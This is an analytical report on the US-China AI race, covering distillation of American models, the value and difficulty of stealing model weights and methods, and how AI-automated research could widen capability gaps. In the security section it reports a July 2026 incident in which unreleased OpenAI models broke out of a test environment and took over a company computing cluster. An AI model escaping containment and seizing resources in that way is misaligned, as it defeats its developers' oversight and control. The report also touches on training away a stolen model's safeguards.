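Distillation also gives Chinese companies some use of American chips, because Claude runs on them when it generates text. Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute", and says it is much easier to get into a forbidden service than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. But the amount of computation is probably modest. If Claude uses 100 billion weights for each token, which is a guess, generating 400 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² calculations, or 2 percent of what DeepSeek needed to train R1. Chips are less efficient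 at generating text than at training, so the saving in chip time would be larger. The text's value comes mainly from the ability of the model that wrote it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's view that distilling at scale still takes substantial compute.

China's government defends the practice. According to an American official, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July called distillation a standard development technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official was quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

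Chinese researchers have been open about training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages.

### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

In the same Reuters investigation, an American official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

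A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because they have neither the unfinished model nor the company's own data, the distilled data is scattered across several American providers' records, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Chinese models do relatively well in science and coding and worse on abstract puzzles, which one would expect if they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if Chinese companies had simply concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

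CNAS still thinks the indirect evidence is strong. Well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into these campaigns, which they would be unlikely to do if the campaigns weren't useful. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". The industry that sells expert-written training data is also less developed in China than in the United States, which suggests to CNAS that Chinese companies get such data from American models instead.

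Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, interprets China's lack of a data industry differently. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren argues that China has plenty of experts who could do the same, but Chinese companies use models instead because it is cheaper and less trouble. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distils from other models, so Beren is informed but has an interest in the question.

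Beren's main argument is that most of the gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. Distilled examples give reinforcement learning a useful start, but R1-Zero was trained without them. A company could also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train on the successful attempts. The main limits would then be how many varied problems the company has and how reliably it can check the answers, and copied text doesn't provide more problems or a reliable way to check answers.

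Lambert agrees that distillation matters less than it did, and expects the trend to continue. In a newer method, a student model generates its own attempts and several teacher models correct it token by token. This requires the teachers' probabilities, so a company has to use its own models or open ones as teachers. Lambert thinks that when American companies move ahead in a new field, distillation helps followers get started and might gain them a few months there.

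*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and found that reinforcement learning mostly made them more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally, while distillation let them solve new ones. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gains in reasoning ability. If the same is true of the much larger training runs of 2026, a good teacher model gives a follower abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not, as well as a faster start.

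Differences between the companies don't suggest that distillation is the main cause of the catch-up. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba took the most from Claude and DeepSeek almost nothing. Yet in the summer of 2026 Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand ranked Moonshot and Z.ai as the best Chinese developers, with Alibaba and DeepSeek together behind them. Moonshot had about an eighth as many exchanges with Claude as Alibaba, and Z.ai isn't among the four companies in SCSP's count. This is weak evidence, because companies may have used other American models, escaped detection or learned from each other.

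Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests a reasonable middle position: distillation makes it cheaper to turn a strong base model into a nearly frontier one, but Chinese companies still have to build the base model themselves. Specialists remain unsure how much each contributes to the catch-up. Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed this question in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert's main takeaway from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

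Epoch's estimate allows a rough guess at how much time distillation saves. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. Without it, the follower would have to wait for better methods to produce the same saving. That would take a year if methods become three times as efficient every year, and just under six months if they become ten times as efficient. The recorded lag of 3 to 8 months might then have been 9 to 20 months without distillation. The true effect is probably smaller, since a company without access to American models could use human experts or open models instead.

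In the earlier example, attacking becomes worthwhile at about 20 months if the leader concedes nothing. So distillation could affect a follower's decision only at the pessimistic end of this range.

### A student needs a teacher it can query

In distillation, imitation alone doesn't train the student to surpass its teacher, however much data a company collects, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student can still overtake the teacher if the developer keeps only the teacher's best answers or adds reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic could query Opus as much as it liked, before and after its release.

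An outsider has to wait until the teacher model is available to customers, then collect data and train. Epoch assumes a new training run takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving its own models. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shortened only the first part of this process. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, probably came out too late for Moonshot to use it in training Kimi K3, which was released in July. Yet K3 came within 3 points of Fable 5 on the index Artificial Analysis was using at the time. If Lambert is right, Moonshot got close to the leader without distilling its latest model.

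The leader can also keep its best models to itself or offer them only to selected customers. Brand expects this to happen more often, while slightly older abilities become cheap and common. Distillation would then keep a follower close to what the leader sells, which might be well behind what the leader's own researchers or government use.

Losing all access to American services would probably hurt some Chinese companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have valuable data of their own. Once one company has built a skill into an open-weight model, others can learn it from that model without using an American service. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American companies now build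 products on Chinese open models too.

The longer-term danger for the follower is that it neglects its own research, as East German industries did when they received stolen technology. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on o1's answers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

A follower may not know how much it depends on the leader's models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it produces with its own chips, talent and data and those it gets from the United States, and consider the influence of distillation "plausibly significant". Benchmark scores include both kinds of capability. A government that judged its ability to catch up by its companies' scores might therefore feel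 secure while they could still distil the leader's models, and discover how much they had relied on those models only after losing access.

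## What would a state gain by stealing a model's weights?

Distillation works only on models that the leader lets outsiders use. A state that steals weights can also get models that the leader keeps for its own staff, and it gets the model itself instead of an imitation. The value of the theft depends on what the state takes and what it already has.

### Weights, methods and chip designs

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that a thief can use stolen weights immediately and adapt the model with further training, without doing any research of its own. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards. Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses.

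Weights reveal the layout of the network, but Banerjee thinks they reveal little else about how the leader built it. An exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could question it about them. A reader of the post suggested that the weights might also hold clues to the training data. The limited information in the weights may not matter much in practice, since an attacker who can copy them has probably taken many research secrets too.

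Unlike stolen weights, stolen methods and code don't give the thief a model to run, but they can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before its publication in 2017 could have made each of its later language models more useful, though it would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train them.

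Better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief whose methods were a year out of date could get almost three times as much from its chips by stealing the newest methods. The advantage lasts until others discover the same methods or something better replaces them, which can take weeks or years. DeepSeek and Moonshot published recipes for reasoning models only about four months after OpenAI had shown such a model.

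Stolen chip designs could help a follower that is short of compute, but they are of little use without a factory that can make the chips, as East Germany found with its memory chip. The software that makes thousands of chips work together is easier to exploit, because the thief can adapt it to chips it already owns.

| Target | What the thief can do with it | How quickly it loses value | What else the thief needs |
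|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and adapt a finished model, even an unreleased one | Within months, as newer models overtake it | Chips to run it and engineers to set it up |
| Methods and code | Train better models of its own | Within weeks or years, depending on how soon others find the same thing | Chips, data and skilled researchers |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Make better chips, or get more from those it has | Probably over several years, since chips stay in use that long | Advanced factories and specialised suppliers |

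### How long a stolen model stays useful

A close follower gains little from stealing a model that is already on sale. If it is four months behind the leader, keeps pace and needs two months to get a stolen model running, its own models will match the stolen one only two months later. Banerjee similarly argues that if open-weight models are a couple of months behind the best, buyers have little reason to pay a high price for stolen weights.

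An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a released one. If the leader has an internal model six months ahead of anything it sells, the same follower is ten months behind that model, and a stolen copy would stay ahead of the follower's own work for eight months. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since the thief could use it to improve its own models.

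Theft also matters more to a follower that can't keep up by itself. Suppose it advances at half the leader's pace and steals the leader's best model once a year. It copies the first model in month 0 and has it running in month 2, when the leader is two months ahead. Over the next twelve months, the follower makes only six months of progress, so its lag grows from two months to eight. It copies another model in month 12 and has it running in month 14, which cuts the lag to two months again.

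The average lag is five months, but it is more than six months a third of the time. A leader that needed a six-month lead to force concessions would have a chance to do so every year.

More generally, if the follower needs d months to deploy a stolen model, steals a new one every n months and advances at a fraction g of the leader's pace between thefts, its lag ranges from d to d + n(1 − g) months. The table shows how much the lag depends on each assumption.

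| Thefts | Months to deploy | Follower's own pace | Range of the lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 | Half the leader's | 2 to 8 months | 5 months |
| Once a year | 2 | No progress of its own | 2 to 14 months | 8 months |
| Once a year | 6 | Half | 6 to 12 months | 9 months |
| Every two years | 2 | Half | 2 to 14 months | 8 months |
| Twice a year | 2 | Half | 2 to 5 months | 3.5 months |
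| Once a year | 2 | Three quarters | 2 to 5 months | 3.5 months |

The last two rows show that stolen methods can substitute for stolen weights. If the thief also takes methods that raise its pace from half the leader's to three quarters of the leader's, it gains as much as it would from a second theft of weights every year. Methods also keep some of their value if the leader later blocks further theft.

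Without theft, this follower would fall another six months behind every year. Repeated theft stops the lag from growing indefinitely, so it is more useful for preventing a lasting power shift than for catching up. But the follower has to keep stealing new models, because otherwise its lag would reach 20 months three years after it deployed the last stolen one. In the earlier worked example, a power shift of about that length was enough to make an attack worthwhile if the leader conceded nothing.

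A follower moving at half the leader's speed that used sabotage instead of theft would have to stop all the leader's progress for a year to cut its lag from eight months to two.

An average lag of five months is no better than Chinese companies have achieved since 2025 through published methods, distillation and their own research. For China, the ability to steal weights may therefore be most valuable as a fallback if those other routes close or the leader stops releasing its best models.

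The illustration assumes that the follower can improve a model it didn't build. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, but it had built K3 and had all the records. A thief without the original data and training code might make slower progress, at least with its first stolen model.

### Running the stolen model

A state needs few chips to run a single copy of a stolen model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes if each is an 8-bit number. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nine of these chips can barely hold the model, and a few more would leave room for the text the model is processing. With that many chips, a state could ask the model hard questions or have it examine an enemy's software.

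Other uses need large numbers of copies. Suppose the leader and the follower have the same model, but the leader has ten times as many chips to run it. If the leader can run a million copies, the follower can run only 100,000. The leader can examine ten times as many programs for flaws, or test ten times as many weapon designs, in the same period. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

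This shortage can change the decision about whether to attack. In the earlier example, a follower whose models match the leader's after two years must recover a little over 60 percent of its lost share for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose half of the leader's advantage comes from the quality of its models and half from the number of copies it runs. A follower with equally good models but a tenth of the chips recovers 55 percent (50 plus a tenth of the other 50), so attacking is still better. With a third of the chips, it recovers about 67 percent, so waiting is better.

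Even this overstates the gains for the thief, whose model is always at least two months old. Chips running a stolen model can't train the next one at the same time, so a country with few chips might not manage even half the leader's pace. If the leader built the model for chips that the thief can't buy, such as Google's own, the thief's engineers have to adapt the software first.

### How hard would a theft be?

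The usual starting point is the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), also published by RAND. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a company's defences could probably stop. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

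| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider needs much less) |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
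| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year. A company with level 3 security is therefore safe from such a country only if the country doesn't target it, and a leading AI company is an obvious target. At $10 million, an operation is also cheap for a government. That is less than twice what DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have cost at market rents, and the stolen model might be much better. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each stolen model would cost about $100 million.

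Nevo and colleagues were less certain about Level 5 than about the other levels, writing only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

Companies don't publish independent ratings of their own security, so outsiders have to judge it from partial evidence. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though the practice was declining. A company that allowed this would fail even the level 2 benchmark, which requires weights to stay on servers. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard intended to stop most criminal groups, but it did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. That is below level 4 and, for insiders, below level 3.

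Evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the basic precautions of levels 1 and 2, and could probably begin on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 need special buildings, vetted staff and checks on suppliers, which can take years to arrange and may require government help. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since recommended that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

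IFP also describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Because the models started inside the company, the incident provides little evidence about how hard it would be for a foreign spy to get in. But it suggests that an intruder who did get in might not have met strong barriers.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and watch for unusually large transfers, but a valuable method may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists about the risks, and several said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The specialists worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much by accident.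 They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees.

These ratings are expert judgements from the May 2025 workshop. AI agents have become much better at hacking since then, so a small team may now be able to do what, under the 2024 levels, only a large one can. Defenders can use the same agents to find their own weaknesses, and it isn't clear which side has gained more.

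### What the public cases show

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved chips and data centres. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, and prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform.

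In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

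On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is weak evidence of Chinese state espionage, but it raises worries about security. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding copied files for a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. A trained agent with government support would presumably have done better. A state could also benefit from such a theft without ordering it, if the thief's company used the secrets in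 that country.

In the second case, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30, 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The device was plugged into the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

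OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its weights, and a microphone couldn't have recorded them. But a microphone might have picked up plans and research ideas, and the specialists RAND consulted feared that kind of leak most.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) ("AI start-up founded by former DOGE members says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours"), based on reporting by *The Washington Post*, adds that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. It then got in through commercial software that Anthropic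 uses for administration and sales.

The researchers reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic says they didn't reach its weights or the code of its AI systems, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its program for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report and thought Cathedral had found a serious problem.

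Cathedral's failure against Anthropic's own software is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, though withstanding a start-up for a few days is much easier than withstanding an intelligence agency for a year. The chats are less reassuring, because staff who discuss unreleased models in an ordinary messaging system may reveal methods to someone who has no access to the weights.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

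None of these three cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, though weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Both leaks began with people who had legitimate access, and neither model was the best of its time.

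None of the well-known incidents is a confirmed case of a state stealing a model's weights, but a state may still have succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet, and its government may classify the details. Banerjee points out that the thief has good reasons for silence too, because admitting to the theft would harm it diplomatically and lead the company to tighten its security, which might leave the thief with only one chance.

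The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against a theft if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 30 percent. If such a theft would become public four times in five, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 8 percent. If it would become public only one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. The inputs are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth for a state that keeps the model to itself.

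The absence of reported thefts is better evidence about thieves who want to sell or publish a model than about those who would use it in secret. A developer can make a model give an unusual response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious product. Developers can also examine the weights that Chinese companies publish, so those models are unlikely to be simple copies of American ones. Neither check works on a model kept inside a ministry or an intelligence agency.

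The leader may not know that another government has stolen its model. The follower could therefore be closer behind, and have less reason to attack, than public measurements of the lag suggest.

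## Would catching up still work once AI automates AI research?

How much a three-month lag matters depends on how much AI improves in three months. AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If that speeds up progress a great deal, a follower could stay three months behind while the gap in capability grew large enough to be decisive. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that a follower can safely wait.

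### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, examines this with a model of a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's pace depends on how many chips it uses for research and on how good its models already are, because better models do better research.

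The model assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace of research, so growth in chips doubles the pace once a year. With the same chips, AI at level 1 does research ten times as fast as AI at level 0. If F is the leader's capability and t is the time in months, its monthly progress is

0.0123 × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

The leader speeds up from about 0.012 a month to 0.35 a month, 28 times as fast. It crosses the whole range in 18 months, taking 15 months to get halfway and 3 to cover the rest.

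The table applies these assumptions to followers that stay a fixed number of months behind.

| Constant lag | Gap at the start | Gap when the leader is halfway | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

A follower that stays six months behind has covered less than a third of the range when the leader finishes. Even one that stays three months behind, about the lag Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026, still has half the range left to cover.

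These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but each also leaves a one-in-ten chance that it takes much longer, with the threshold ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years across the forecasts.

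The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the leader takes 18 months. If the leader takes 36 months, a constant six-month lag still produces a final gap of 0.60. The result depends more on how much research speeds up as models improve. With a threefold speed-up instead of a tenfold one, the final gap is 0.59. With no speed-up it is 0.45, all of which comes from the growth in chips.

The scale also doesn't directly measure military power, so a gap of 0.7 may or may not be enough to find a rival's submarines.

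### How much can the follower borrow?

A follower doesn't have to do all its own research. In Gan's model, its monthly progress is

own research + 0.106 × gap

The second term is algorithmic diffusion. Each month, the follower learns enough from the leader to close about a tenth of the gap between them. At the start, when the follower is six months behind and the gap is 0.058, diffusion contributes about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

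Gan calculated the 81 percent from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The project judged that the follower lags by about six months and would need about twelve to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan worked out how much diffusion would make those two estimates consistent. If catching up took only about nine months, diffusion would supply 61 percent.

Catching a halted leader takes twice as long as the lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. In the first six months the follower closes about three fifths of the gap. It then has less left to learn from the leader, and its own slow research has to do more of the work. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be

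T = ln(1 + u) / 0.106

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is about 4.4, which gives 16 months. The answer falls to 12 because the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips.

A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even without any diffusion. That is less than the six-month lag because both now have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

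If neither side stops, the two equations together give the following race.

| | Start | Month 12 | Month 18, when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Follower's capability | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Gap | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Lag | 6 months | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |

One reply to the objection is that a follower learns most when the gap is largest. In the model, diffusion does grow elevenfold along with the gap, but the leader's own pace grows even more. At the end, the leader advances by 0.35 a month and the follower by only 0.08. The lag in months gets shorter, so the follower seems to be catching up, but the gap in capability is eleven times as large as at the start.

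Catch-up time is misleading in the same way. It starts at 12 months and, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, never falls below 9.9 months in a full-speed race. So it improves slightly while the follower's position becomes much worse.

The assumption that diffusion always closes the same fraction of the gap may also overstate how much a follower can catch up. East German industries that were furthest behind got no clear benefit from stolen information, and the same could happen to AI developers who try to copy methods designed for models far more advanced than their own. But a follower's own AI systems might help it understand and apply those methods, which is help that East German engineers didn't have.

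### Has the acceleration begun?

Anthropic has published the most data on how much of its research AI does. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

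In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track the share of AI research done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development"), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of the work AI did.

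By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. Anthropic's own model did the rating, so the 26 percent may be too high. Overrating is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way.

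An increase in AI's share of the work doesn't prove that models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at that question directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

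- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.
- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
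- With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80 percent figure. It models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only about 46 percent, because the added labour has to share the same chips for experiments. A company therefore has good reason to buy more chips when its researchers become more productive. Once Tadepalli counts those chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

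For a follower, the difference matters, because it could steal a model that is good at research but not the chips.

Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, though he thought researchers' rapidly growing spending on OpenAI's coding agent showed that they found it useful. METR's assessment deserves more weight because it came out two months later and METR had access to much more internal data, but it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

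It is also unclear how far the acceleration could go. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

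The follower's best hope is probably that bottlenecks slow the leader down. Developers might run short of useful data, or progress on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. IFP also thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because each further improvement might be harder to find. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

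A bottleneck would help the follower most if it stopped the leader almost completely. In Gan's model, the follower would then catch up in about a year. If the bottleneck only limited the speed-up from better models to threefold, a constant six-month lag would still leave a final gap of more than half the range.

### Chips matter more when AI does the research

A country with few chips but many talented researchers can do quite well while people do most of the research. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and an equally good workforce progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. Once AI does the research, labour also depends on chips, because each copy of a model needs chips to run. If all the labour came from AI, the same follower would have a tenth of the leader's labour as well as its compute, and its pace would fall to 10 percent of the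 leader's.

In Gan's model, which is more favorable to the follower, research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips advances at about 32 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The table shows, using the paper's formula, how long a follower that starts six months behind would take to catch up with a halted leader without any diffusion.

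| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| The same | 4.4 months |
| Half | 6.0 months |
| A quarter | 8.0 months |
| A tenth | 11.3 months |
| 1.7 percent | 20.3 months |

In Gan's main scenario, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Diffusion cuts its catch-up time from about 20 months to 12, the same reduction it would get from having five times as many chips.

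China is almost certainly better off than that, but public figures don't allow a good national comparison. MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, so Anthropic's more than tenfold advantage over them, and OpenAI's even larger one according to Epoch AI, exaggerate the disadvantage of Chinese developers as a whole. 祁 expects the shortage to become more painful. Training a model to act as an agent means letting it attempt long tasks repeatedly in real or simulated software. This takes a lot of compute, and better designs for the initial training don't remove that need.

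Better training methods partly make up for a shortage of chips. If they keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could reproduce one of the leader's training runs after about 27 months. If the follower's stock of chips also doubled every six months, it could do so after about 11 months.

Falling costs help a follower that needs to reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to find the flaws in its own military networks. They help much less in a race, because the leader can use the same savings to build something better. Falling costs might therefore protect a follower against some uses of the leader's AI without narrowing the gap between them.

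### Models that outsiders never see

Followers can't distill models that the leader keeps to itself, and leaving those models out makes the measured lag too short. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* contains two informal estimates of the gap. One participant put it at less than two months, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Anthropic had released a model slightly weaker than Kimi in February. Another replied that Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and that the true gap was therefore about six months.

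Companies have more reason to keep a model to themselves when it can help build the next one. IFP warns that automated research could create a growing gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those the public can use.

Secrecy also covers methods. Anthropic cut from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A rival government reading the assessment would learn that Anthropic had sped up, but much less about how it had done so.

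Holding models back becomes more effective as progress accelerates. If the follower in Gan's model can learn only from models that are three months old, and everything else stays the same, its lag grows from six months to about eight instead of shrinking to five. When the leader finishes at 1, the follower is at only 0.21. The newest model it can learn from is at 0.49, so it appears to be 0.29 behind when it is actually 0.79 behind.

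Theft answers the objection better than diffusion does here, because a thief can take an unreleased model. If the follower steals the leader's best internal model in month 16 and needs two months to get it running, the follower has a model at 0.60 when the leader finishes, and the gap is 0.40 instead of 0.64. The stolen model is also better at research than anything the follower has built, and with the same chips it would make the follower's own research about 1.7 times as fast.

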